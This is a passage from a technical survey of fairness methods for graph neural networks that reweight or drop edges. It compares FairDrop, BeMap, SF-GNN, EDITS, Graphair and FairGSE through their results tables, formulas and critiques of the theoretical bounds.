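| Pokec-n | GCN | 68.4 | 73.4 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Pokec-n | BeMap | 68.4 | 71.6 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| NBA | GCN | 72.2 | 78.5 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| NBA | FairDrop | 70.8 | 77.1 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| NBA | BeMap | 67.8 | 78.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

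On Pokec-z, FairDrop lost about three points of accuracy without narrowing either gap. That fits the arithmetic above, since a moderate δ barely changes the mix in such a segregated graph. On NBA, it nearly halved ΔEO but raised ΔSP, though by less than the variation between runs.

FairDrop did better on two other graphs. On Bail, it reached 91.8% accuracy against 85.9% for the GCN and reduced ΔSP from 8.5 to 6.8 points. On Credit, it cut ΔSP from 17.9 to 14.2 points, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 68.4% and varied widely between runs. The accuracy gain on Bail may be the usual benefit of dropout and have little to do with fairness, since the graph's edges are almost unrelated to race and its nodes have about 35 neighbours each.

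BeMap's best result is on Pokec-z, where it cut ΔSP by over 90% while accuracy fell 1.7 points and AUC fell 4.1 points. On Pokec-n, the drop in ΔSP is smaller than the variation between BeMap's own runs. On NBA, ΔSP hardly changed, ΔEO fell by two thirds, and accuracy fell 4.3 points. A version with the GCN's usual normalisation lost 6.8 points of accuracy on NBA. Lin and colleagues also report that BeMap cut ΔSP by 66% and ΔEO by 64% on Bail, and ΔSP by 41% and ΔEO by 30% on Credit.

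It is puzzling that BeMap succeeded so well on Pokec-z. Lin and colleagues used a small version of the graph, with 5,631 nodes and an average of 6.4 neighbours per node. If 95% of its edges are within-group, as in the Pokec-z graph that Jiang and colleagues measured, and the cross-group edges are spread evenly, about seven nodes in ten have no cross-group neighbour. BeMap can only drop some of these nodes' within-group neighbours, and it drops very few because the nodes have so few to begin with.

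The choice of neighbours seems to matter more than the theory suggests. On Pokec-z, ΔSP was 1.5 points when Lin and colleagues used the balance score to select neighbours and 5.0 points when they gave all neighbours the same chance of selection (both figures are for the version with the GCN's normalisation). On NBA, the score cut ΔEO from 12.0 to 3.8 points but lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 65.4%, which is most of the accuracy loss on that graph.

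BeMap requires the group label of every node within two hops of any node whose neighbours it samples. Computing the scores involves visiting every two-hop neighbourhood once, which takes longest around nodes with many neighbours. The sampling then repeats for every node in every epoch. For attributes with more than two values, BeMap samples each group present in the neighbourhood down to the size of the smallest one, so a single neighbour from a rare group can shrink the whole sample to one node per group.

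### SF-GNN: only the within-group edges that spread most

FairDrop and BeMap treat all of a node's within-group edges alike, apart from the balance scores. SF-GNN, which Lu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is based on the idea that some of these edges spread group information much further than others. Without its nonlinear functions, a network with L layers multiplies the features by the normalised adjacency matrix L times. One node's influence on another then depends on the number and strength of the paths of up to L steps between them. Nodes with many neighbours lie on many of these paths. So do the edges of a triangle, because each pair of its corners is connected both directly and through the third.

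For each edge, SF-GNN computes three yes-or-no values:

- Hᵢⱼ = 1 if the two nodes share a group.
- Uᵢⱼ = 1 if at least one of them is a hub, meaning that its degree is at or above the q-th quantile of all degrees.
- Tᵢⱼ = 1 if they have at least one neighbour in common, so that the edge closes a triangle.

The mask of "bias-prone" edges combines them:

Bᵢⱼ = Hᵢⱼ ∧ (Uᵢⱼ ∨ Tᵢⱼ)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". During message passing each neighbour's message is multiplied by a factor αᵢⱼ. For unmarked edges the factor is 1. For marked edges it is 0 with probability p and γ otherwise, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

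The loss is the usual classification loss plus a parity penalty with weight λ. The weight rises linearly from 0 to its full value over the first 100 epochs, so that the penalty does not dominate before the network has learned anything about the labels.

Lu and colleagues chose the settings by grid search, which means trying every combination from short lists:

| Setting | What it controls | Values tried |
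|---|---|---|
| p | chance of dropping a marked edge | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| γ | weight of a marked edge that survives | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| q | degree quantile that defines a hub | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| λ | strength of the parity penalty | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |

These ranges make the filter less selective than its description suggests. With q = 0.5, half of all nodes count as hubs, and since hubs have more edges, well over half of all edges usually touch one. The triangle rule selects many of the rest. The NBA graph has only 403 nodes, and players have at least 41 neighbours on average, so two players would share about four neighbours even if the edges were random. Nearly every within-group edge there closes a triangle, so the mask includes almost all within-group edges.

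The filter is also mild. On average, a marked edge keeps (1 − p)γ of its weight, from 81% at the gentlest settings to 49% at the harshest. If SF-GNN marks all nine within-group edges of the ten-neighbour node, the cross-group share of the total weight rises from 10% to between 12% and 18%, compared with 25% for FairDrop at δ = 0.25. But SF-GNN keeps 5.4 to 8.3 edges' worth of weight, while FairDrop keeps 3, so with SF-GNN the node loses much less of the information its neighbours provide about the label.

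Lu and colleagues compared SF-GNN with a plain GCN on five graphs, averaging over ten runs.

| Graph | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, SF-GNN | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, SF-GNN | ΔEO, GCN | ΔEO, SF-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 62.5 | 72.2 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| German | 65.1 | 70.6 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Credit | 66.0 | 72.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Income | 63.8 | 74.6 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 13.0 | 3.1 |
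| Pokec-n | 84.9 | 91.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

ΔSP fell on all five graphs, most clearly on Income and NBA. ΔEO rose on German and Pokec-n, though by less than the variation between SF-GNN's runs. Accuracy rose by 5 to 11 points on every graph, which is surprising for a method that discards information.

The filter is unlikely to be the main reason, because in Lu and colleagues' ablation the same network without the filter is nearly as accurate. SF-GNN also uses residual connections (each layer adds its input to its output), batch normalisation, and a multilayer perceptron that makes the final prediction.

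The plain GCN is also a weak baseline on some datasets. On Credit, it reaches 66% accuracy and SF-GNN reaches 72.5%, while a classifier that predicts the same label for everyone gets 78%. Lu and colleagues weight the loss to make up for the imbalance between labels, which discourages the network from favouring the common label and probably explains SF-GNN's low accuracy. On NBA, their GCN is almost ten points less accurate than Lin and colleagues'.

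SF-GNN has the lowest ΔSP of all the methods on NBA and Pokec-n, but on Credit six of the seven fairness methods in the comparison have a lower ΔSP. The effect of the settings on the gap is also hard to predict. On German, ΔSP was 3.1 points at the lowest value of λ, 1.4 at the middle value and 3.5 at the highest, so a stronger penalty did not reliably reduce the gap.

SF-GNN computes its mask once, before training. Computing the degrees takes time proportional to the number of edges. To find the triangles, it compares the neighbour lists at the two ends of each edge, which takes time that grows with the length of the shorter list. After that, an epoch takes about as long as for an ordinary GNN, and Lu and colleagues say that a CPU is enough for all their experiments.

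They also say that the trained model needs no group labels to make predictions. But building the mask requires the group labels of the nodes at both ends of every edge. In these datasets the test nodes belong to the same graph as the training nodes, so building the mask uses the test nodes' group labels too.

Like the other two methods, SF-GNN does little for a node without cross-group neighbours, since the filter only weakens the messages that node receives. Nodes with few edges face less risk than under FairDrop, because a node with a single marked edge loses it in at most 30% of epochs, compared with 75% for a within-group edge under FairDrop at δ = 0.25. *FairSample* warns more generally that a poorly designed edge-sampling method may improve neither accuracy nor parity.

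### When group labels are missing

All three rules depend on whether two linked people belong to the same group, but in practice some people's groups are often unknown. Lina and Silva (2023), in *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes*, list FairDrop among the many methods that need complete group labels. They point out that gaps in such data are rarely random. In census and health surveys, for example, missing answers correlate with gender, age and race.

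Imputation fills in the missing groups with guesses, often based on a node's neighbours. This is risky for an edge rule because the guesses depend on the same edges that the rule may drop or down-weight.

Suppose a woman has six male and four female neighbours, and her own gender is missing. Filling it in with the majority gender of her neighbours labels her male. FairDrop then treats her six edges to men as within-group and her four edges to women as cross-group. At δ = 0.25, she keeps on average 1.5 of the edges to men and 3 of those to women. The share of her edges that are actually cross-group falls from 60% to 33%. With the correct label, it would have risen to 82%.

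Imputation can also hide the disparity. In a small credit example, Lina and Silva find a statistical parity gap of 0.25 among the people whose gender is known. Assigning the rest the most common gender among their neighbours gives a gap of 0.09, but the least favourable assignment gives 0.47. A developer who relied on the imputed labels could conclude that the classifier needs no correction.

They then studied the most harmful patterns of missing group labels. Finding the worst pattern exactly is computationally hard, so they instead hid the groups of the nodes with the fewest neighbours, which GNNs tend to predict less accurately. When fewer than half of the group labels were known, a GCN trained to impute the others consistently underestimated the link between group and label. This is a problem for edge rules, because the nodes with the least reliable group labels also have the fewest edges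 to lose.

Lina and Silva's method, BFtS ("Better Fair than Sorry"), fills in missing group labels in the way that makes fairness hardest to achieve. Two networks work together to choose the labels, while the classifier is trained to keep the resulting fairness gap small. In their experiments, BFtS often balanced fairness and accuracy better than the alternatives when labels were missing adversarially. An edge rule could use the same imputed labels, although the worst case for a fairness loss need not be the safest basis for choosing which edges to drop. *Grad2Fair* (2026) proposes a gradient-driven method that doesn't need group labels.

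## Learning the edge weights

FairDrop, BeMap and SF-GNN use rules set in advance to decide which edges lose influence, and a rule that suits one graph can fail on another. FairDrop, for example, narrowed the parity gap on Bail but not on Pokec-z. Other methods add a measure of group disparity to the loss and use gradient descent to adjust the edges to reduce it. FairAdj (2021) learned a fair adjacency matrix in this way for link prediction. For node classification, EDITS changes the graph before any network trains on it, Graphair trains a second network to propose edge changes, and FairGSE learns a separate weight for each existing edge.

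### How an edge becomes a parameter

An edge's coefficient in a GCN changes smoothly with the edge's weight aᵢⱼ, so training can adjust aᵢⱼ the same way it adjusts an entry of the weight matrix W. It calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if aᵢⱼ grew slightly, then moves aᵢⱼ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a within-group edge adds to the disparity term, that edge weakens a little at each step.

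The designer has to choose which pairs of nodes get a parameter. If every pair gets one, training can create edges as well as weaken them, but the adjacency matrix of Pokec-z has 4.6 billion entries. Restricting the parameters to existing edges cuts the number to about a million, but then a node whose neighbours all belong to its own group can never gain a neighbour from the other group.

Minimizing a disparity measure alone can also produce a useless graph. If training linked all nodes to each other with equal weight, one averaging step would give them all the same vector. The network would then have to predict the same label for every node, and ΔSP and ΔEO would both be zero. Methods that learn edges therefore need extra loss terms that keep the new graph close to the original or preserve the differences between nodes.

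Gradient descent produces fractional edge weights such as 0.37. EDITS rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end, Graphair draws zeros and ones at random during training, and FairGSE keeps the fractions.

### EDITS: making the groups' distributions match

*EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes a dataset's features and edges before training, without using task labels, so that any GNN can be trained on the debiased data. The method is designed to make the two groups' feature distributions as similar as possible, both before and after message passing.

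The measure of similarity is the Wasserstein distance: the smallest average distance by which the values in one group must move to reproduce the distribution of the other. For two groups of equal size and a single feature, one can sort both lists and average the differences between values of the same rank. If group 0 has the values 1, 2 and 6 and group 1 has 2, 3 and 4, the differences are 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is 4/3. Both groups have a mean of 3, so comparing averages would show no difference at all. In symbols,

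W(P₀, P₁) = inf_π E₍ₓ₀,ₓ₁₎∼π ‖x₀ − x₁‖₁

where π ranges over all ways of pairing values from P₀ with values from P₁, and the infimum selects the cheapest.

EDITS compares the two groups' features before propagation and after each of H propagation steps. Each step multiplies the features by αA_norm + (1 − α)I, where A_norm is the adjacency matrix with the GCN's degree normalisation. Dong and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives a node's own value and its neighbours' values equal weight. For each feature, a node's original value and its value after each step form a vector of H + 1 numbers. EDITS minimises the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions of these vectors, averaged over all features.

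The later stages matter because edges can create a difference between groups that the original features lack. Dong and colleagues built a graph of 1,000 people in which men and women had the same feature distributions, but the men with the highest values formed one tight community and the women with the lowest values formed another. After propagation, the men's and women's distributions differed.

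Searching over all pairings is intractable, so EDITS uses an equivalent form of the distance:

W(P₀, P₁) = sup_f ( E[f(x₀)] − E[f(x₁)] )

Here f gives each vector a score, and the supremum covers every f whose output never changes faster than its input. For each feature, a single-layer neural network learns the f that pushes the groups' average scores as far apart as possible. EDITS clips this network's weights to a fixed range to limit how steep f can be, so the result approximates the distance up to a constant factor. If L₁ is the sum of these separations over all features, each epoch runs as follows:

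1. Adjust the scoring networks to increase L₁, so that it tracks the current distance, and clip their weights.
2. Adjust the features to decrease L₁ + μ₁‖X̃ − X‖² + μ₂‖θ‖₁. The new features X̃ are the old ones with each column m multiplied by a factor θₘ between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the edges to decrease L₁ + μ₃‖Ã − A‖² + μ₄‖Ã‖₁, then average Ã with its transpose so that it stays symmetric.

The squared terms keep the result close to the original data. Without the one weighted by μ₁, for instance, EDITS could set every θₘ to zero, which would remove all distance between the groups along with all the information in the features. The terms with μ₂ and μ₄ push small entries to zero, which keeps the graph sparse. No term uses the labels, so EDITS preserves label information only insofar as it stays close to the original data.

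After the last epoch, EDITS sets the features with the smallest θₘ to zero and converts the weights in Ã back to 0 or 1. It creates an edge where the weight rose from 0 by more than r times the largest rise in the matrix, and deletes one where the weight fell from 1 by more than r times the largest fall. All other entries return to their original values. Suppose r is 0.5, the largest rise is 0.04 and the largest fall is 0.6. A missing edge with a learned weight of 0.03 becomes a full edge, while an existing edge whose weight fell to 0.75 goes back to 1. The final graph can therefore differ substantially from the optimised one. Because the thresholds are relative, some entries flip even when every learned change is tiny.

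### What EDITS costs and achieves

EDITS stores a four-byte number for every pair of nodes, so Ã takes 3.6 GB for the 30,000 nodes of Credit and 18 GB for Pokec-z. Its gradient takes the same amount again. This is why Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FairGSE*, could run EDITS on Credit with a 24 GB graphics card but ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) reports the same pattern for link prediction. Dong and colleagues used much smaller versions of the Pokec graphs.

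The table gives their results for a GCN trained on the original data and for one trained on the data from EDITS. UCSD34 is a Facebook friendship network of 4,132 students in San Diego, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the student's major as the label. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Graph | AUC, original | AUC, EDITS | ΔSP, original | ΔSP, EDITS | ΔEO, original | ΔEO, EDITS |
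|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z (small) | 67.8 | 67.4 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Pokec-n (small) | 63.2 | 61.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| UCSD34 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| German | 74.5 | 71.0 | 43.1 | 2.0 | 33.8 | 0.6 |
| Credit | 73.6 | 70.2 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Bail | 86.9 | 86.0 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

Both gaps fell on all six graphs, while AUC dropped by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The gaps also fell on all six when Dong and colleagues trained two other GNN designs, GraphSAGE and GIN, on the same altered data. This supports their claim that the method does not depend on the GNN design.

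The drop on German is large, but Dong and colleagues report F1 rather than accuracy, and EDITS has an F1 of 82.4% there. About seven in ten clients in that dataset are good risks, so a classifier that called everyone a good risk would have the same F1 and no gap. The AUC of 71.0% shows that the network still ranks clients usefully, but not how many it rejects.

Dong and colleagues also take the results as support for their measure of structural bias, the average Wasserstein distance after propagation. Both structural bias and ΔSP fell, but not in proportion. EDITS lowered structural bias by only 7% and ΔSP by 79% on UCSD34, compared with 47% and 29% on Credit. Structural bias covers every feature direction in which the groups differ, while ΔSP depends only on the directions that the classifier uses.

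The closeness weight μ₃ controls how much the edges may change. On German, lowering μ₃ from 100 to 0.1 reduced ΔSP from 34.2 to 4.0 points and F1 from 82.3% to 79.5%. Lowering it by another four orders of magnitude reduced ΔSP by only two more points and F1 by another 1.4 points.

### Graphair: learning edge changes against an adversary

Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Automated Data Augmentations* that every fixed rule assumes some property that a fair graph should have, and that the right property may vary between datasets. Their method, Graphair, assumes no such property. It trains an augmentation model g to turn the original graph (A, X) into an altered copy (A′, X′), and tests whether another network can recover the groups from the copy.

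The augmentation model works in stages:

1. A GCN computes an embedding for every node, and a multilayer perceptron turns it into a vector zᵢ.
2. The probability of an edge between i and j in the copy is pᵢⱼ = sigmoid(zᵢ · zⱼ), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. Graphair draws each edge at random with that probability.
4. A second perceptron computes a probability of keeping each feature of each node, and Graphair sets the features that lose the draw to zero.

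Because every pair of nodes gets a probability, the copy can contain edges that the original lacks. Sampling each edge as 0 or 1 has no useful derivative, so Graphair uses the standard Gumbel-Softmax trick. It adds random noise to the log-probability, passes the result through a steep sigmoid and rounds it to 0 or 1, but ignores the rounding when computing gradients.

Two more networks take part. The adversary k predicts each node's group from the altered copy. The encoder f turns a graph into node vectors, producing hᵢ from the original graph and h′ᵢ from the copy. The full objective is

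min_(f, g) max_k  α·L_adv + β·L_con + γ·L_rec

with

L_adv = (1/n) Σᵢ [ sᵢ log ŝᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − ŝᵢ) ]

L_con = (1/2n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(hᵢ, h′ᵢ) + ℓ(h′ᵢ, hᵢ) ]

L_rec = −Σᵢⱼ [ aᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − aᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ) ] + λ‖X − X′‖²

Each round first updates f and g by one step to reduce the whole sum, with k fixed, and then updates k by one step to increase L_adv.

L_adv is the fairness term, and ŝᵢ is the adversary's probability that node i belongs to group 1. L_adv is 0 when the adversary is always right and certain, and about −0.69 when the groups are equal in size and the adversary can only guess. The augmentation model is trained to lower L_adv, which makes group membership harder for the adversary to predict.

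On its own, this term would let the graph collapse. Ling and colleagues point out that g could link every node to every other and set all features to zero, leaving nothing for the adversary to find and nothing for a classifier to use. The contrastive term L_con prevents this. For each node it uses

ℓ(hᵢ, h′ᵢ) = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, h′ᵢ)/τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)/τ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) ) ]

where sim compares two vectors after a small perceptron has transformed them, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when a node's vector from the original graph resembles its vector from the copy more than it resembles any other node's vector. If all nodes in the copy looked alike, no such match would be possible.

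L_rec keeps the new graph close to the original by penalising edge probabilities that contradict the original edges and features that differ from the original ones. Setting its weight, γ, to zero lowered accuracy and widened the fairness gap. As in EDITS, no loss term uses the task labels. The contrastive term preserves information that distinguishes nodes from each other, which may not be the information that predicts their labels.

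For the final predictions, Graphair uses the encoder f to compute node vectors from the original graph, with its edges unchanged, and trains a simple classifier on them. The altered copy is not used at this stage, so any gain in fairness must come from f, which was trained to produce similar vectors for the original and the copy.

Ling and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities, but it applies to classifiers that take the altered copy as input. It is also loose. With n′ for the size of the larger group, M for the largest log-loss on any one node and L*_adv for the value that the best possible adversary achieves, it reads

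gap ≤ 1 + L*_adv · n(1 − e^(−M)) / (n′M)

Suppose the groups are equal in size and the best adversary can only guess, which gives L*_adv = −0.69. If the probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99, M is 4.6 and the bound is 0.70. Yet the true gap would be zero, since any classifier with a gap would let an adversary beat chance. The more serious limitation is that the adversary used in training is a two-layer GCN, and a group signal that it misses can still reach the classifier.

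### Graphair's results beside FairDrop

Ling and colleagues compared Graphair with FairDrop and with GRACE, a contrastive method not designed to improve fairness. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Graph | Method | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | GRACE | 70.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| NBA | FairDrop | 69.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| NBA | Graphair | 69.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Pokec-z | GRACE | 68.3 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
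| Pokec-z | FairDrop | 67.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Pokec-z | Graphair | 68.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pokec-n | GRACE | 67.8 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Pokec-n | FairDrop | 67.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Pokec-n | Graphair | 67.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Graphair has the smallest gaps on all three graphs, and its accuracy is less than a point below GRACE's. On Pokec-z its ΔSP is less than half of FairDrop's, and the difference exceeds the variation between runs. On NBA the advantage is too small to mean much. The test set has about 181 players, perhaps 49 of them from overseas, so changing the prediction for one overseas player moves ΔSP by two points.

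The FairDrop figures are not comparable with those Lin and colleagues obtained from a GCN trained on labels, because Ling and colleagues ran FairDrop's edge dropping inside GRACE, which learns node vectors without labels. Their table also has no GCN trained directly for accuracy. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) later re-examined Ling and colleagues' node classification claims and tried Graphair on link prediction.

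The learned copies had lower sensitive homophily than the original graphs, as the theory of balanced neighbourhoods would suggest. In one example from the NBA graph, FairDrop, which cannot add edges, removed most of a player's edges, while Graphair removed one and added one to a player from the other group. Graphair's change preserves more of the averaging that helps the label classifier.

Like EDITS, Graphair works with every pair of nodes, but it can train on small samples of the graph. On Pokec, each batch came from 1,000 random walks of length 3. A batch therefore had at most 4,000 nodes and 16 million pairs, compared with 4.6 billion pairs in the full graph. The augmentation model can then change edges only between nodes in the same batch. Sampling let Ling and colleagues train on an artificial graph with a million nodes, where ΔSP was 15.6 points for Graphair, 29.6 for FairDrop and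 47.1 for GRACE. The Graphair and FairDrop figures varied by 9 points or more between runs. Graphair took the longest to train of all the methods compared.

### FairGSE: one weight per edge and an entropy to maximise

FairGSE avoids the memory problem by learning weights only for existing edges. Each edge has a free parameter θᵢⱼ, and its weight is sigmoid(θᵢⱼ), which is always between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these parameters to maximise the graph's two-dimensional structural entropy. Ye and colleagues designed FairGSE after observing that several fairness methods shrink the gaps on Credit by predicting the positive label for almost everyone, which raises the false positive rate.

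Imagine a walker who moves along the edges of the graph, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and an observer who records every step in binary code. The code for a node has two parts, one for its group and one for the node within the group. The observer writes the group part only when the walker crosses into another group. Structural entropy is the average number of bits per step. In symbols,

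H(G) = −Σ_g Σ_(v in g) (d_v / vol(G)) log₂(d_v / vol(g)) − Σ_g (cut(g) / vol(G)) log₂(vol(g) / vol(G))

Here d_v is the total weight of node v's edges, vol(g) is the sum of d_v over the nodes in group g, vol(G) is the same sum over the whole graph, and cut(g) is the total weight of the edges leaving g. The first sum is large when the nodes within each group have similar d_v. The second sum grows with the weight of cross-group edges.

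In a graph with two groups of 500 nodes, where every node has the same total edge weight and a share x of it is on cross-group edges, the first sum is log₂ 500 = 8.97 bits and the second is x. H therefore keeps rising past the balanced point, from 9.02 at x = 5% to 9.47 at x = 50% and 9.97 at x = 100%. Jiang and colleagues' amplification value is 7.4 for a node whose ten neighbours all belong to the other group, the same as for a node with nine neighbours from its own group and one from the other. A graph with maximal entropy would reveal the groups again, this time through the opposite group's average. Real graphs are unlikely to get that far, since only about 4% of the edges in Credit and Pokec are cross-group and FairGSE cannot add more.

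Ye and colleagues also expect higher entropy to reduce false positives, because it evens out total edge weight among nodes with different labels. However, the formula does not use the labels, so higher entropy reduces false positives only if the uneven weights happen to disadvantage nodes with the negative label.

### Whether the entropy bound constrains the gap

Ye and colleagues support the method with a theorem:

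ΔSP ≤ √( 2(H_max − H(G)) )

with the same bound for ΔEO. H_max is log₂ n plus the entropy of the group split, −Σ_g (n_g/n) log₂(n_g/n), where n_g is the number of nodes in group g. Raising H(G) should therefore force the gap down. The argument identifies H_max − H(G) with the information that the walker's position carries about the group, notes that no network can extract more than that, and converts the information into a limit on the gap.

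But H(G) can never reach H_max. A node's identity determines its group, so recording the group separately adds no information, and H(G) is at most log₂ n. H_max − H(G) is therefore at least the entropy of the group split, whatever the edge weights. The table shows the resulting minimum value of the bound, using group sizes derived from the homophily expected under random linking.

| Graph | Smaller group | Entropy of the split (bits) | Smallest possible bound on ΔSP |
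|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 50% | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Pokec-z | about 36% | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| Pokec-n | about 29% | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Credit | about 9% | 0.43 | 0.93 |

ΔSP cannot exceed 1 by definition, so the theorem rules out nothing on either Pokec graph. On Credit the floor is 0.93, while Ye and colleagues measured a gap of 0.15 for a plain GCN. If both age groups have the same average number of links, the bound with Credit's original edges is at least 1.25, so it cannot reach that floor. A companion theorem limits the false positive rate to r/(1 + r) plus the same square root, where r is the share of negative labels. For Credit that is 0.18 plus at least 0.93, which also exceeds 1.

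The bound can fall below 1 only when the smaller group has less than about 11% of the nodes, and in that range the last step of the proof fails. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the nodes and the node vectors reveal the group completely. The vectors then carry 0.29 bits of information about the group, and the proof gives a ΔSP of at most 0.76. But a classifier that predicts 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else has a ΔSP of 1. The inequality that Ye and colleagues use holds for groups of equal size but can fail when the sizes are very unequal.

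Entropy may still be a useful heuristic, because raising it shifts weight towards cross-group edges. But the theorem cannot explain FairGSE's results. On Credit, smaller weights on the entropy term also gave the better trade-off, which is odd if entropy is the main source of the gain.

### The contrastive term and the anchor graph

FairGSE uses two graphs to keep the learned weights from drifting. The learner graph Aˡ has the trainable weights. The anchor graph Aᵃ starts as the original adjacency matrix and receives no gradient updates. The same GNN encodes both, and a contrastive loss similar to Graphair's rewards it when a node's vectors from the two graphs match each other better than they match other nodes' vectors. The full loss is

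L = L_task + λ₁L_cont − λ₂H(Aˡ)

where L_task is the usual classification loss. (The formula as printed subtracts a term that already contains a minus sign, which would lower the entropy. This is presumably a misprint.) Unlike EDITS and Graphair, FairGSE uses the labels while it learns the edges, although L_task depends on the anchor graph and so affects the edge weights only indirectly.

A fixed anchor would keep pulling the network towards the bias in the original edges. Ye and colleagues therefore let it follow the learner slowly. Every epoch,

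Aᵃ ← τAᵃ + (1 − τ)Aˡ, with τ = 0.9999

The network makes its predictions from the anchor graph, which changes very little with this τ. After 1,000 epochs, the original matrix still makes up 90% of the anchor graph, and its share would take about 6,900 epochs to fall to half. If the learner gave within-group edges on Credit a weight of 0 and cross-group edges a weight of 1 for all 1,000 epochs, the cross-group share of the anchor graph's total weight would rise only from 4.0% to 4.4%.

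FairGSE therefore predicts from nearly the original graph, so any sizeable gain must come through the weights of the GNN, which the contrastive loss trains to give similar vectors on both graphs. Graphair predicts from the original graph itself, so any gain must come entirely through the weights. EDITS is the only one of these methods whose edge changes directly affect the predictions.

Ye and colleagues compared FairGSE with a plain GCN on the full-size graphs.

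| Graph | Method | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | GCN | 75.71 | 74.07 | 14.63 | 12.31 |
| Credit | FairGSE | 75.08 | 74.53 | 5.09 | 3.37 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 69.72 | 75.22 | 1.68 | 2.44 |
| Pokec-n | FairGSE | 71.10 | 77.24 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| Pokec-z | GCN | 69.62 | 75.77 | 2.28 | 2.13 |
| Pokec-z | FairGSE | 70.30 | 78.08 | 0.96 | 1.38 |

On Credit, FairGSE cut ΔSP by about two thirds and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The drop in ΔSP is well outside the variation between runs. The false positive rate fell from 46.0% to 41.5%, but this change is smaller than the GCN's variation of 11 points. Labeling everyone positive would still be more accurate, but the false positive rate would be 100%. On the Pokec graphs, the plain GCN's gaps were only about two points, and the improvements are about as large as the variation between its runs.

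In the same experiments on Credit, EDITS reached 73.4% accuracy and a ΔSP of 11.5 points, so FairGSE did better on both. The EDITS result varied by nearly five points between runs and is hard to distinguish from the plain GCN's.

### Other recent methods that weight edges

Recent methods that weight edges differ in what, if anything, they optimise. The model of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues learns its edge weights for accuracy alone and handles fairness elsewhere. It builds on neural sheaf diffusion, a kind of GNN in which each edge has small matrices instead of a single number. A perceptron computes the matrices from the features of the two linked nodes. The matrices let an edge transform a neighbour's vector as well as scale it, which helps when linked nodes are unlike each other. If the matrices are reduced to single numbers, the model becomes a graph attention network, a common GNN that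 learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

In the simplest of three variants, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues make the model fairer by replacing the Laplacian Δ, the matrix that drives the diffusion, with

Δ + γzzᵀ

where z has an entry 1/n₁ for each node in group 1 and −1/n₀ for each node in group 0, scaled to unit length. The product of z with the node values is proportional to the difference between the two groups' averages. At every step, the extra term lowers the values of the group with the higher average and raises those of the other, and γ sets how strongly.

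The matrix zzᵀ has an entry for every pair of nodes, so the term acts like a weak link between each pair, pulling nodes in different groups together and pushing nodes in the same group apart. The network can compute the product from z alone, so it doesn't have to store the matrix. But it needs the group of every node, including those whose labels it is predicting.

Other methods set the weights with a formula instead of learning them. *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (2025) weights edges by the inverse of each group's share, so that messages from the under-represented group count for more. It also tests adversarial training aimed at statistical parity or equal opportunity. *FnRGNN* (2025), which predicts continuous quantities, combines feature similarity with a penalty that weakens cross-group edges. FairDrop does the opposite. For a node with nine within-group neighbours and one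 cross-group neighbour, halving the weight of the cross-group edge raises the amplification value from 7.4 to 8.8. FnRGNN also adjusts the node representations and the predictions, so a smaller gap could come from those steps despite the edge weights.

*Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025) also optimises the whole graph, but does so to infer unknown edges from data observed at the nodes. The method assumes that a diffusion process over the graph produced those data. A penalty favours balanced connections between groups or between individual nodes. When the true graph is unbalanced, the penalty makes the estimate less accurate.

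Two other methods do not learn edge weights. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour rule to build a second graph with more mixed neighbourhoods, then trains the network against an adversary. *FairProp* (2026) imposes a fairness constraint on each propagation step. It targets only statistical parity, so a good result on that measure would not carry over to ΔEO.

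## Adding cross-group information instead of removing edges

Removing a within-group edge hides some information about a person's group membership, but it also discards any information in that neighbour's features that could help predict the label. *FairSIN* raises this objection to both dropping edges and masking features, which it calls filtering, and argues that this loss makes predictions less accurate even as they become fairer.

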